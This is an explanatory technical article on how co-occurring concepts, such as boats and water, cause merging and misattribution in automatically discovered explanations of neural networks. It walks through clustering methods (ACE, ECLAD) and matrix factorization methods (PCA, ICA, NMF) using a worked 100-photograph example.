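# How co-occurring concepts mislead automatically discovered explanations of neural networks

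## How concepts are discovered, and what co-occurrence means

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "boat", through many numerical steps. A training algorithm determines those steps by adjusting a very large set of numbers until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. No programmer writes down why a picture should count as a boat, so anyone who wants to know has to look inside the trained network. Concept-based explanation is one way to do this. It describes what the network does in terms of concepts, which are properties that a person can name and that may be present in an input, such as water, boat or striped.

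In the older form of the technique, people choose the concepts and collect labelled examples of each. Automatic concept discovery needs no labels. A program searches the network's internal values for patterns that recur across inputs, and researchers present those patterns as the concepts behind the network's decisions.

Boats mostly appear on water, so a pattern that recurs with boats will usually recur with water too. The search may then return one pattern for both concepts (merging), someone may give the pattern the wrong name, or the explanation may attribute to water an output that the boat produced (misattribution). This problem predates today's methods. A system in *Automatic Concept Discovery from Parallel Text and Visual Corpora* (2015) grouped words by their meaning and by how the matching images looked. It put "swimming" and "pool" into one concept, possibly because they occur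 together so often, and it grouped "German" with "German Shepherd" because its data never showed one without the other.

### Activations and concept directions

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers from the previous layer and computes a new list. The activations are the list that a chosen layer computes for one input. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) splits the network at that layer into a function *h*, which turns the input *x* into activations *a = h(x)*, and a function *g*, which computes the output from *a* alone.

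A list of *p* numbers is also a point in a space with *p* dimensions, and a concept direction is a vector in that space that researchers take to stand for a concept. This idea rests on the linear representation hypothesis. In the version given in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026), the activations are approximately a sum of fixed vectors, one per concept, each multiplied by how strongly that concept is present in the input. There is good evidence that many concepts behave this way, including the language of a text and particular landmarks.

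Finding a direction for a concept is simple with labelled examples. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method, which is to record activations for images that contain the concept and for random other images, train a linear classifier to separate the two groups, and take the vector at right angles to the boundary. This vector is called a concept activation vector.

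### From inputs to ranked concepts

Discovery without labels begins with a choice of inputs, the discovery data. Many image methods take pictures from a single class, say everything labelled "boat". The program runs the network on these pictures and stacks their activations as the rows of a matrix *A*. Then it groups or factorizes them. Fel and colleagues show that the main methods all look for two smaller matrices such that

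*A ≈ UVᵀ*.

The columns of *V* are the candidate concept directions, and each row of *U* gives the amount of each direction in one input. All the methods minimize the squared difference between *A* and *UVᵀ*, but under different constraints. ACE, a clustering method, assigns each input (in practice a piece of an image) to exactly one direction. Principal component analysis requires the directions to be perpendicular, and non-negative matrix factorization allows no negative amounts. A sparse autoencoder is a network that expresses activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

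The squared difference does not depend on whether a direction matches one nameable property. If boat and water nearly always appear together, a single direction containing both reconstructs most of the activations well.

The patterns come out as columns of numbers without names. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) notes that people also have to work out what the concepts mean in models that learn them without labels during training. Commonly, a person looks at the inputs that score highest on a pattern and picks a word, or a program compares the pattern with labelled images. The last step attaches an importance score, which measures how much the concept contributes to an output. TCAV, which uses concept activation vectors, is a well-known way to compute one. Mistakes in early steps affect the later ones. If the factorization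 has merged water and boat, no single-word name for the pattern can be right, and an importance score for "water" measures the mixture.

### One hundred photographs

Take 100 photographs with these contents:

| | Boat | No boat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No water | 2 | 48 | 50 |
| Total | 42 | 58 | 100 |

Two concepts co-occur when they appear together more often than they would if they were independent. In this example, water appears in 50% of the images, a boat in 42%, and both in 40%. If the two were independent, both would appear in only 0.50 × 0.42 = 0.21, or 21%, of the images. The difference, 0.40 − 0.21 = 0.19, is the covariance. Dividing it by the product of the two standard deviations, √(0.50 × 0.50) and √(0.42 × 0.58), gives a correlation of about 0.77. Co-occurrence need not be symmetrical. Here, 95% of the images with a boat contain water, while 80%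 of the images with water contain a boat.

Now suppose that water adds a vector **w** to the activations and boat adds a vector **b**, and that the two vectors are perpendicular and have length one. If we ignore everything else in the pictures, the 100 activations fall on four points: 48 at zero, 10 at **w**, 2 at **b** and 40 at **w + b**. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses the same kind of model on a much larger scale, with 16,384 concept directions in a space of 768 dimensions, so the directions cannot all be perpendicular.

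The two concepts have a correlation of 0.77 in the photographs, but the network in this example keeps them completely separate, because **w** and **b** are at right angles. If a method still returns **w + b** as a single concept, the error does not come from how the network represents them.

### Three datasets that can carry the correlation

Concepts can be correlated in the network's training data, in the discovery data, or in the probe data, which are the labelled inputs researchers use to name or test a concept direction. The same correlation causes different problems depending on which of these datasets it appears in.

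Correlation in a network's training data can change what the network relies on and how it arranges its directions, whereas correlation in the discovery data changes only what the search finds. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) isolated the second effect by keeping the weights of two language models fixed. They trained concept finders on generated sentences with known properties, making positive sentiment and the topic of science coincide more and more often. Linear classifiers trained with labels and one type of sparse autoencoder got worse only once the correlation exceeded 0.5. Because the language models never changed, the whole decline came from the concept finders' training data.

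The choice of discovery data can also hide a correlation. A class-by-class method would use only the 42 boat pictures from the table. Boat doesn't vary among them, so its covariance with water is exactly zero, even though 40 of the 42 pictures show both. When every picture in the data contains a boat, a low correlation therefore doesn't rule out that boat and water usually occur together.

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) point out in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* that probe data usually come from somewhere other than the training set. They explained one scene classifier with two labelled image collections, ADE20k and Pascal. For each of 32 concepts, they compared the vectors learned from the two collections by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The average similarity was below 0.1. "Dog"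 was among the top concepts for the corn-field class with Pascal but not with ADE20k. They suspect that the makeup of the collections explains such differences. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images.

*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) tested a skin-cancer classifier on images with the outline of a microscope lens inserted. This artifact did not appear in the training data, so the classifier could not have learned to use it as a sign of cancer, and its correct importance was zero. But when the team raised the correlation between the artifact and melanoma in the probe data from 0.30 to 0.94, the importance assigned to it by a linear probe (a simple classifier that detects a concept from activations) also rose, up to 12% of the total across all concepts.

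### Forms of co-occurrence

Concepts can co-occur more or less often and in different ways, and the type of co-occurrence matters more than you would expect from the correlation coefficient. The photographs differ between the table's cases, but the shares showing water and showing a boat stay fixed, except in complete co-occurrence, which requires the two shares to be equal.

| Form | Both | Water only | Boat only | Neither | Correlation |
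|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 21 | 29 | 21 | 29 | 0 |
| Partial co-occurrence | 40 | 10 | 2 | 48 | 0.77 |
| One-way implication | 42 | 8 | 0 | 50 | 0.85 |
| Complete co-occurrence | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 1 |
| Mutual exclusion | 0 | 50 | 42 | 8 | −0.85 |

When two concepts always occur together, the activations are either zero or **w + b**, which isn't enough to determine how to divide the sum. Mueller and colleagues note that no method, with or without labels, can separate such a pair unless it makes further assumptions. In theory, a few inputs with only one of the concepts are enough to make separation possible.

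In a one-way implication, every boat is on water, but some water has no boat. The correlation is almost the same as in the partial case, but the two pictures of a boat on dry land are gone. The remaining points are zero, **w** and **w + b**, and the directions **w** and **w + b** ("water" and "boat on water") fit them exactly as well as **w** and **b**. Hierarchies of categories have this form, since a golden retriever is always a dog. *Feature Hedging* (2025) uses conditional probabilities to distinguish hierarchy from correlation. In its strict hierarchy, one feature never appears without the other. In its correlated version, the same feature appears in 20% of cases where its companion is present and 10% of cases where its companion is absent.

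Mutually exclusive concepts also confuse explanations, because the presence of one is evidence against the other. Nicolson and colleagues used synthetic images in which each shape has one colour, and often found negative cosine similarities between the vectors for different colours. Their vector for "red" therefore also encoded "not blue" and "not green". *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) traces the same effect in photographs of celebrities to the labelled data. Vectors for concepts that often appear together, such as beard and mustache, tend to point in similar directions, while vectors for mustache and makeup point away from each other.

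How an experimenter can separate two concepts also depends on whether they occupy the same pixels. An experimenter can cut a boat out of the surrounding water and paste it elsewhere. But a zebra shares its pixels with its stripes, as the sky does with its blue, so cropping can't separate them. Separating an object from its texture requires repainted images, or images of other things with the same texture and other views of the object.

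### Context reliance, shared encoding and errors of the method

Suppose a discovery method, applied to a boat classifier, returns the direction **u** = (**w + b**)/√2, and somebody names it "water" because water fills most of the area in its top-scoring pictures. Moving the activations one unit along **u** raises the network's boat score by 0.71. The resulting explanation is that water is important for recognizing boats.

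If the boat score depends on **b** alone, moving along **u** raises it by 0.71 and moving along **w** doesn't change it, so explaining the score by water is an error of the method. But if the score depends on **w** alone, moving along **u** raises it by the same 0.71, and water is a correct explanation. This is context reliance, where the network uses the accompanying concept. A third possibility is shared encoding, where the network itself represents boat and water along one direction. A merged pattern then describes the network accurately, whatever we call it.

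Ordinary accuracy tests are poor at telling these apart. A network that answered "boat" whenever it detected water would be right on 88 of the 100 photographs. All the information is in the other 12, the ten empty stretches of water and the two boats on land. For the pure cases, they would give the following results:

| Situation | Boat on a trailer | Empty lake | Effect on activations of adding a boat or adding water |
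|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the method | high boat score | low boat score | two different directions |
| Context reliance | low boat score | high boat score | two different directions |
| Shared encoding | same score as the lake | same score as the trailer | one direction |

The last column requires matched pictures of the same lake with and without the boat, and of the same boat with and without the lake. Subtracting the activations within each pair shows what each concept adds. The equal scores in the last row are based on the assumption that boat and water add equal amounts along the common direction. In that case, no later layer can distinguish the lake from the trailer.

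*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) reports a version of the trailer test on two real classifiers. It compares them on the same photographs, using heatmaps of the pixels that contributed to each decision. The older type, a Fisher vector classifier, recognized boats mainly by the water at the bottom of the picture, while a deep neural network used the boat's silhouette. On a picture of a shipwreck on land, the deep network still used the outline as evidence for a boat, but the Fisher vector classifier scored the picture strongly against "boat" and labelled it "aeroplane". Their average precision on boats was fairly close, at 77% for the deep network and 71% for the Fisher vector classifier. An explanation that named water would have been correct only for the Fisher vector classifier.

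Context also affects deep networks. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted objects onto backgrounds that fitted them less and less well and tested 35 vision models. Every model was less accurate on the worst-fitting backgrounds than on the best-fitting ones, by roughly 9 to 19 percentage points. When shown only the background, six representative models correctly named the missing object in 13.3% of pictures, choosing from 1,000 labels. So reliance on context is usually a matter of degree, and the background can help one model but hurt another. In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), masking the background raised object recognition from 62% to 71% in LLaVA but lowered it from 91% to 76% in InternVL.

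Shared encoding is harder to predict from the data. The tiny networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) put features that always appeared together at right angles, rather than giving them a single direction, and put features that never appeared together at opposite ends of one line. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) reports a similar tendency over 1,200 training runs. As the experimenters reduced co-occurrence, the share of runs with two features in nearly opposite directions rose from 13 in 240 to 116 in 240, though the change also altered how often each feature appeared. Prieto and colleagues found that the arrangement depends on how many dimensions are available. When a small network had to fit 12 correlated features into fewer than six dimensions, it arranged them in a circle that followed their correlations. With six to ten dimensions it used opposite pairs, and with twelve it kept every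 feature separate. High co-occurrence in the training data is therefore weak evidence of shared encoding, and determining whether concepts share an encoding requires examining the activations.

Finding two clearly separate directions does not show that the network uses both. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, warns that a probe may detect a concept accurately even though later layers never use it. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), experimenters studied networks that count objects by copying activations from one image's run into another's. Some middle-layer activations changed the answer although probes could read little from them, while some in the final layer clearly revealed the count but had no effect on the answer. So to establish that a boat classifier relies on water, an experimenter has to change the water, either in the picture or along **w**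 in the activations, and see whether the boat score changes. Bersch and colleagues caution, however, that when objects are pasted into a picture, the scaling and visible seams alone may reduce accuracy somewhat.

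## Clustering image segments

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, a method that cuts photographs into pieces and groups the pieces that produce similar activations. It needs only a trained classifier and some photographs of one class. Many later methods build on ACE or are compared with it.

The team applied ACE to Inception-V3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each class, ACE takes 50 photographs and divides them using SLIC, a program that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour. It divides each photograph three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, parts of objects and textures. This yields about 7,250 segments per class (50 × 145). ACE surrounds each segment with grey, enlarges it to the size of a full photograph and records the network's activations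 at one late layer. Earlier layers are better for comparing colours and textures, and later ones for comparing objects, so the team picked a layer that does reasonably well at both.

K-means then divides the activations into 25 clusters. It searches for the 25 centres that minimise the sum of squared distances from each point to its nearest centre. ACE keeps the 40 segments closest to each centre and discards the rest, along with any cluster whose segments come from only a few photographs. This leaves at most 1,000 of the 7,250 segments. Each remaining cluster is a candidate concept, and TCAV gives it an importance score.

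### Where co-occurrence enters

Cutting the photographs into segments helps protect against co-occurrence, because a photograph of a boat at sea can yield segments that contain only water. If SLIC cut the 100 photographs of the running example perfectly, every segment would fall at **w**, **b** or zero, and none at **w + b**. K-means with three clusters would then find water and boat exactly.

Segments often contain two things because SLIC groups pixels by colour and position, without information about what objects they belong to. Ghorbani and colleagues chose it for its speed and acknowledge that a segment may include several objects or textures. When SLIC makes 15 segments, the average segment covers about 7% of the photograph, so one that contains a distant boat will usually contain some sea too. Since each segment goes into a single cluster, it can't count as an example of both concepts.

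Using a single class causes a different problem, because the class's usual surroundings are in nearly every picture and ACE's filter favours whatever is common. The filter keeps a cluster if its segments come from more than half of the photographs, and keeps rarer clusters only if they contain many segments. In Ghorbani and colleagues' example, asphalt appears in almost every picture of a police van and should form a cluster, while grass from a single picture should drop out. This is sensible for listing what is typical of the class. But among 50 boat photographs with the proportions of the running example, only the two or three showing a boat on land could separate boat from water, and the filter tends to remove what is distinctive about them. Pictures of empty lakes are missing altogether because they belong to other classes.

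Segmenting at three resolutions creates a kind of co-occurrence that does not exist in the world. ACE divides each photograph once at each resolution, so every pixel belongs to three segments. A pixel on a zebra's leg may lie in a large segment showing most of the animal, a medium one showing the leg and a small one showing only stripes. K-means can put the large segment into a "zebra" cluster and the small one into a "striped" cluster. The two clusters then look like separate discoveries, although they share some pixels and erasing one from the picture damages the other.

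Clustering can also split one concept into several. In one case, ACE returned three clusters of ocean surface (wavy, calm and shiny), all with similarly high importance scores. Ghorbani and colleagues leave open whether the network represents the three differently.

### K-means on the hundred photographs

The running example shows what k-means does when the pieces are not clean. For simplicity it clusters whole photographs, where ACE would cluster segments, so the activations are again 48 points at zero, 10 at **w**, 2 at **b** and 40 at **w + b**. With two clusters, four ways of dividing them are almost equally good:

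| Division into two clusters | Sum of squared distances |
|---|---|
| Water / no water | 9.92 |
| Water or boat / neither | 10.00 |
| Boat / no boat | 10.18 |
| Boat on water / everything else | 10.27 |

At its best, k-means divides the photographs by water. The first cluster contains all 50 water pictures and nothing else, so a person looking through it would rightly call it "water". However, its centre is **w** + 0.8**b**, because 40 of the 50 pictures also contain a boat. That vector is 39 degrees from **w** and only 6 degrees from the merged direction **w + b**. A cluster can therefore have exactly the right members even when its centre, used as a concept direction, badly mixes two concepts.

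The choice of water over boat is also sensitive to small changes in vector length. If **b** were 2% longer than **w**, the best division of the same photographs would be by boat, and the centre of the boat cluster would be **b** + 0.95**w**.

Allowing more clusters doesn't solve the problem. With three, the best division is into boats, empty water and neither, and the boat centre is still **b** + 0.95**w**. With four, k-means fits the data perfectly, with centres at zero (neither), **w** (water without a boat), **b** (boat without water) and **w + b** (boat on water). No cluster stands for "boat", since k-means has divided the 42 boats into 40 on water and 2 on land. A rule against rare clusters would delete the cluster of two, leaving "boat on water" as the only boat concept. Collecting 10,000 photographs in the same proportions would produce the same centres.

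### Swimming pools and German Shepherds

The system in *Automatic Concept Discovery from Parallel Text and Visual Corpora* made mistakes of this sort in 2015, when it merged "swimming" with "pool" and "German" with "German Shepherd". It was built to match pictures with sentences rather than to explain a network, and it clustered words rather than segments. It took 5,309 words and short phrases from the captions of 8,000 photographs (five captions each), kept the 2,877 that a simple classifier could recognize in the pictures, and grouped those into 1,200 concepts.

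To compare "swimming" and "pool" visually, the system trained a classifier for each term, applied it to the pictures captioned with the other term, and took the lower of the two median scores. These classifiers used activations for the whole photograph, so they could not separate the swimmer from the pool. Taking the lower score gives some protection when every swimmer is in a pool but most pools are empty. But if most pool pictures contain swimmers, both scores can be high. The language measure, based on word use in Wikipedia, also depended on which words occur together.

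The concept that included "swimming" and "pool" also included "diving" and "blue pool". "German" and "German Shepherd" always occurred together. The researchers expected a larger collection of captions to help, but it would need captions that mention something German other than the dog.

Combining the two measures fixed some errors. The system grouped "wedding" with "church" when it used pictures alone, and with "birthday" when it used language alone. When it used both, it grouped "wedding" with "bridal party" and made "church" a separate concept. The system had to group terms to merge equivalent ones, such as "ride bicycle" and "ride bike". But a high similarity score can mean either that two terms describe the same thing or that they describe different things that appear in the same picture.

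### The intruder test

Ghorbani and colleagues checked ACE's clusters by showing people six images and asking which one was conceptually different. Thirty people each answered 15 questions made from ACE's clusters and 15 made from hand-labelled concepts. The participants identified the different image 99% of the time for ACE's clusters and 97% of the time for the hand-labelled concepts.

This result doesn't show that each cluster represents a single concept, because a cluster that consistently mixes two concepts also passes the test easily. If five of the images show a hull with a strip of sea below it and the sixth shows a tree, everyone will pick the tree, whether the cluster stands for boat, water or both. The test measures whether the members of a cluster resemble one another, and boats on water do. Detecting the mixture would take intruders that contain only one of the two concepts,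 such as a piece of open sea in one question and a boat on a trailer in another. If people could pick out both intruders, the cluster's members would have to share both boat and water.

A second experiment hints at this ambiguity, because people agreed much more about which segments belonged together than about what those segments had in common. They first had to tell four segments from one cluster apart from four random segments of the same class, and 95.6% of their choices were right. When they then described the cluster in one word, on average only 56% of them used the most common word or a synonym. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head".

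### Pixels instead of segments

Several later methods try to locate concepts more precisely. *ECLAD* (Posada-Moreno, Surya and Trimpe, 2022) clusters pixels instead of segments. It runs each whole photograph through the network once. In a convolutional network, the type that ACE and ECLAD explain, the activations form a grid that roughly matches positions in the picture. ECLAD enlarges the grids from four layers to the size of the photograph and stacks them, so each pixel has its own list of numbers. K-means then clusters the pixels from all the classes together.

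This removes several of ACE's problems. There is no grey filling, each pixel belongs to one cluster instead of three segments, and pictures from other classes can supply water without boats. Posada-Moreno and colleagues argue that ECLAD merges correlated features only if the network encodes them similarly, but this claim is too strong. Suppose the pixels lie at zero, **w** and **b**. If k-means may use only two clusters, two of these three groups must share one, even though the network keeps water and boat at right angles. The researchers warn that complex tasks need more clusters for this reason. A pixel's description also includes its surroundings, because one number in a late layer summarizes a wide area of the picture. The description of water next to a hull may therefore contain traces of the hull.

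ECLAD was tested on six sets of artificial images in which the exact position of every object was known. In one set, the network had to tell a letter A from a letter B, and every image also contained an irrelevant plus sign. In an example run, ECLAD found separate concepts for A, B and the plus sign, while ACE found B and the plus sign but missed A and returned several clusters of background. Over 20 repetitions with each of five kinds of network, however, ECLAD's regions matched the true ones only about as well as ACE's did. ACE did well on objects with clear outlines, and ECLAD did well on features with vaguer boundaries. ECLAD had a clearer advantage in its importance scores.

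Some of the mixing may come from the network being explained. *SegDiscover* (Huang, Chen and Rudin, 2022) clustered segments of everyday scenes using activations from four networks, three trained on images without labels and one trained to classify labelled photographs. With the classifier, 50.2% of pixels were assigned to the right category, compared with 54.6% to 56.5% for the others, and segments containing prominent objects tended to include part of the surroundings. Huang and colleagues believe that a network trained on image labels learns about an object's context as well as the object. If so, a segment that extends from a boat into the sea may reflect something the classifier has learned, and a sharper segmentation would hide it.

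### Better segments

The other approach is to keep using segments, as ACE does, but cut them better. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) presents HU-MCD, which replaces SLIC with the Segment Anything Model, a network trained on object outlines that people had drawn or checked. Instead of using grey filling, HU-MCD passes the segment's outline through the network together with the picture, and the layers after the first ignore whatever lies outside the outline. Even a good outline can leak information, since a piece of sea cut out around a boat has a boat-shaped hole. HU-MCD therefore shrinks any segment that covers more than a quarter of the picture, so that large background segments reveal less of the object's shape.

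Grobrügge and colleagues gave 41 people a harder task than finding an intruder. Each question showed a picture with one region highlighted and five concepts discovered for the same class, and people had to say which concept the region belonged to. They were right 70% of the time for HU-MCD, 43% for ACE and 31% for MCD, the method that HU-MCD extends. The tasks differ too much to compare the 43% directly with ACE's earlier 99%. Unlike the intruder test, this task tests whether the concepts within a class are distinct from each other. People called 50% of MCD's concepts recognizable, compared with 46% of ACE's, but they matched regions to MCD's concepts less accurately because the concepts within a class looked so alike.

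For the class "tailed frog", HU-MCD found human hands as a separate concept, even though all the photographs came from that class and hands often appeared with the frogs. Good outlines can make up for a narrow choice of photographs when the two things occupy different parts of the picture. But the study covers only ten classes, and it measures what people can recognize. The outlines come from a model that learned to divide pictures as people do, so a clean "hand" segment is weak evidence that the classifier itself represents hands separately.

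### Testing against known positions

*CENDRe* (Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe, 2026) extends the idea from photographs to signals that change over time, such as machine vibrations. It describes every moment of a signal much as ECLAD describes every pixel. It makes 50 small clusters, then joins similar ones, choosing the final number of concepts from the data. This addresses ECLAD's problem of having too few clusters. It locates a concept by calculating which parts of the signal would make the concept more strongly present if they increased.

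The test signals each had 400 time steps, with squares, triangles or semicircles inserted at known positions. For the best-matching concept, the researchers measured how much of the region marked by the method lay inside the true shape. Over nine datasets, the average was 0.65 for CENDRe and 0.74 for the time-series version of ECLAD, so the newer method was worse at covering the shapes. Holzapfel and colleagues suggest that the networks used only parts of each shape, such as a square's corners, and that CENDRe marked only those parts. This is plausible, and CENDRe's importance scores agreed better with the true positions. But it also shows that such tests are limited, because the experimenters know where they put the square but have to assume that the network uses all of it.

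The datasets also included a third shape that was not supposed to decide the class. In the harder versions, it appeared in 40% of one class and 60% of the other, and the methods ranked much as before. The shape's correlation with the class was only 0.2, far below the 0.77 between boat and water in the running example. The shapes never overlapped, so these datasets do not test concepts in the same position.

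A separate group of datasets comes closer to that case, because its patterns were vibrations in particular frequency bands, which can occur in the same stretch of signal at once. Marking moments in time showed nothing interpretable, but CENDRe can also mark frequencies, and those marks did identify the bands. However, one concept in the published example combined a middle-to-high band with very low frequencies. The researchers take this to mean that the network itself combines them, but a clustering error could look the same, and the marked frequencies alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

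### When concepts share pixels

A mask over a photograph cannot separate a zebra from its stripes, because a more accurate outline of the zebra is also a more accurate outline of the stripes. Marking frequencies works for vibrations because two that happen at the same time remain distinct in frequency.

The artificial images used to test ECLAD have the same limitation. The letter A always had the texture of cork, and the letter B was always green. If ECLAD finds a cluster that covers the A, the test counts it as correct, whether the network recognizes the letter by its shape or its texture. Posada-Moreno and colleagues treat this as an advantage because the same masks are valid either way, but the masks can't be used to tell which property the network has learned.

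K-means assigns each pixel or segment to a single cluster, so even with added pictures of cork in other shapes and of the letter A in other textures, it would count a cork-textured A as cork, as an A, or as a separate concept, "cork A". To count it as both cork and an A, a method has to describe one set of activations as a sum of several directions. CRAFT, which uses square crops instead of segments, does this by factorization.

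## Matrix factorization of activations

Factorization methods describe the activations for one photograph as a sum of several directions. In matrix form,

*A ≈ UWᵀ*.

Here *W* holds the concept directions (the matrix written *V* earlier), and *U* again holds the amounts.

Without further requirements, this problem has infinitely many solutions. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018) show in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* that, for any invertible matrix *Q*, the pair *UQ* and *W(Q⁻¹)ᵀ* has the same product as *U* and *W*. In the running example, the directions **w** and **w + b** reproduce all 100 photographs exactly, just as **w** and **b** do. With these new directions, an empty lake is one unit of **w**, a boat at sea is one unit of **w + b**, and a boat on land is one unit of **w + b** minus one unit of **w**.

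The main methods narrow the choice by adding different requirements:

| Method | Amounts (*U*) | Directions (*W*) |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | uncorrelated | perpendicular |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | statistically independent | any |
| Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) | never negative | no negative entries |

### Principal component analysis

PCA subtracts the average activations and then looks for the direction in which the photographs differ most. Each further direction has to be perpendicular to the ones before it. Everything PCA uses is in the covariance matrix, which for the 100 photographs is:

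| | Water | Boat |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Boat | 0.19 | 0.2436 |

The direction of greatest variance is 0.71**w** + 0.70**b**, which accounts for 88% of the variance. The pictures that score highest on it show boats at sea. The other component, 0.70**w** − 0.71**b**, accounts for the remaining 12% and contrasts water with boats. It puts the ten empty lakes at one end and the two boats on land at the other, and gives nearly the same score to the 88 pictures that show both or neither.

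PCA does not find the true directions **w** and **b**, even though they are perpendicular, as PCA requires. PCA also requires the amounts of water and boat to be uncorrelated, and they have a correlation of 0.77.

Even weak co-occurrence would tilt PCA's axes substantially here, because the tilt depends on the ratio of the covariance to the difference between the two variances, and the variances are almost equal. If the correlation were only 0.05, the first component would still lie 38 degrees from **w**, although it would account for just 53% of the variance.

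Fel and colleagues, whose 2023 paper put these methods into one framework, warn that PCA applied to a single class can miss a concept that is present in every example, such as the dog's head in pictures of dogs. In the running example, only the water varies among the 42 boat pictures, so PCA would return **w** as its one component. An explanation of the class "boat" would then list water and leave out the boat.

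The same paper compares how much the directions change when each method runs on different subsets of the pictures, using three image classifiers. PCA was the least stable, with scores of 0.38 to 0.43 (lower is more stable), against 0.14 to 0.17 for NMF and 0.04 to 0.08 for k-means. This may be partly because a small change in the data can rotate PCA's axes a lot when two variances are nearly equal, as they are for water and boat. A stable method can still merge concepts, since it can return **w + b** every time if every subset contains mostly boats at sea.

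### Independent component analysis

ICA requires the amounts to be statistically independent instead of requiring the directions to be perpendicular. Independence means that knowing how much boat is in a picture gives no information about the water. The true amounts are far from independent, since water appears in 95% of the pictures with a boat and 17% of those without one. More photographs would not remove this dependence, because it comes from where boats are found. ICA has recovery theorems, but they assume independence, so they do not apply here.

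In this example, no other pair of directions gives exactly independent amounts either, so an ICA program picks the least dependent pair by some measure. One common measure is kurtosis, which is high when most values are close to the average and a few are extreme. The contrast between water and boat has high kurtosis because only 12 of the 100 pictures have extreme values. ICA based on kurtosis would therefore return directions within about three degrees of PCA's.

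Mutually exclusive concepts also violate ICA's independence assumption. *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* (Donoho and Stodden, 2003) considers pictures of a figure whose arm can be in one of several positions. An arm that is up cannot also be down, so the positions are dependent and ICA's model does not apply, even though the parts are real. The paper studies NMF as a way to find such parts.

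### Non-negative factorization

NMF allows only addition, which suits networks that set negative activations to zero, as many image classifiers do. For the running example, suppose **w** and **b** have no negative entries and do not overlap, so some units respond only to water and others only to boats.

With one component, NMF returns about 0.74**w** + 0.67**b**. This differs slightly from PCA's first component because NMF does not subtract the average. The squared lengths of the 100 activations add up to 92, and the merged direction leaves only 5.8 of that unexplained.

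With two components, NMF recovers **w** and **b** exactly. The non-negative combinations of two directions form a wedge between them, or a cone when there are more directions. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes concept extraction in general this way. The wedge must contain all the data, and its edges cannot go beyond **w** or **b** because they would then have negative entries. The lakes lie exactly on **w** and the boats on land exactly on **b**, so only the wedge between **w** and **b** fits. The pair **w** and **w + b** fails because representing the two boats on land would require minus one unit of water.

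If the two boats on land are missing, the data fill only the wedge from **w** to **w + b**. The edge for "boat" can then lie anywhere between **w + b** and **b** without any loss of accuracy. The other combinations follow in the same way:

| Photographs available | Direction for water | Direction for boat |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | **w** | **b** |
| No boats on land | **w** | anything from **b** to **w + b** |
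| No empty water | anything from **w** to **w + b** | **b** |
| Neither of these | anything from **w** to **w + b** | anything from **b** to **w + b** |

The third row also applies to a search restricted to the 42 boat pictures. In that search, the two boats on land determine the direction for boat, but the direction for water may contain any amount of boat, up to as much boat as water.

*Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis and Rajkó, 2022) shows that a factorization with two components is unique exactly when each direction has a positive entry where the other has a zero, and each concept appears in some picture without the other. For larger problems, Gillis and Rajkó prove that one direction can be identifiable while others are not, as **w** is when no picture shows a boat on land. Chemists have long faced the same question when they try to recover the spectra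 of single compounds from measurements of mixtures.

The amounts behave in the opposite way. If no picture shows a boat on land, NMF still recovers the amount of boat in every picture, up to scale, but the amount of water becomes arbitrary. If NMF returns **w + b** as the direction for boat, the amount of water in every boat picture falls from one to zero, and the "water" pattern applies only to empty lakes. The "boat" pattern still picks out exactly the pictures with boats, so checking its name against labels would reveal no error. But moving the activations along it would also add water, which would raise a boat score that depends only on water.

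### When a factorization is unique

Donoho and Stodden first asked under what conditions NMF finds the correct parts. They start by showing that if every number in the data is above some positive minimum, there are infinitely many non-negative factorizations, because the data lie well inside the region of non-negative values and many different cones fit around them. Uniqueness therefore depends on the data containing zeros, and so on concepts being absent from some inputs.

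They then proved that NMF recovers the parts if each part, in each of its positions, has a pixel that nothing else affects, and if the collection contains every combination of positions. Taken literally, the second condition would require more than 33 million pictures for 25 concepts that can each be present or absent.

The Swimmer test collection has 256 small pictures of a stick figure with four limbs, one picture for each combination of four possible positions per limb. NMF found the 16 limb positions, but faint copies of the torso appeared in several of them. The torso is in every picture, and each limb is always in exactly one position, so attaching the torso to all four positions of one limb reproduces the collection perfectly. Spreading the torso over several limbs also works. Similarly, in a class of boat pictures that all show the sea, NMF can attach the sea to any set of patterns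 if every picture contains exactly one of them.

Later conditions do not require every combination. Separability requires each concept to have one picture in which it appears alone and one unit that responds to it alone. Gillis and Rajkó call this rather strong and say that most datasets do not satisfy it. *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) describes how researchers relaxed it to the sufficiently scattered condition, which requires the data to spread widely enough towards the edges of the cone, but not to reach its corners. For example, if the concepts are water, boat and sky, the pictures meet this condition when each shows two of the three, one three times as strongly as the other, and all six such pairings occur. The directions must also meet the condition across the network's units.

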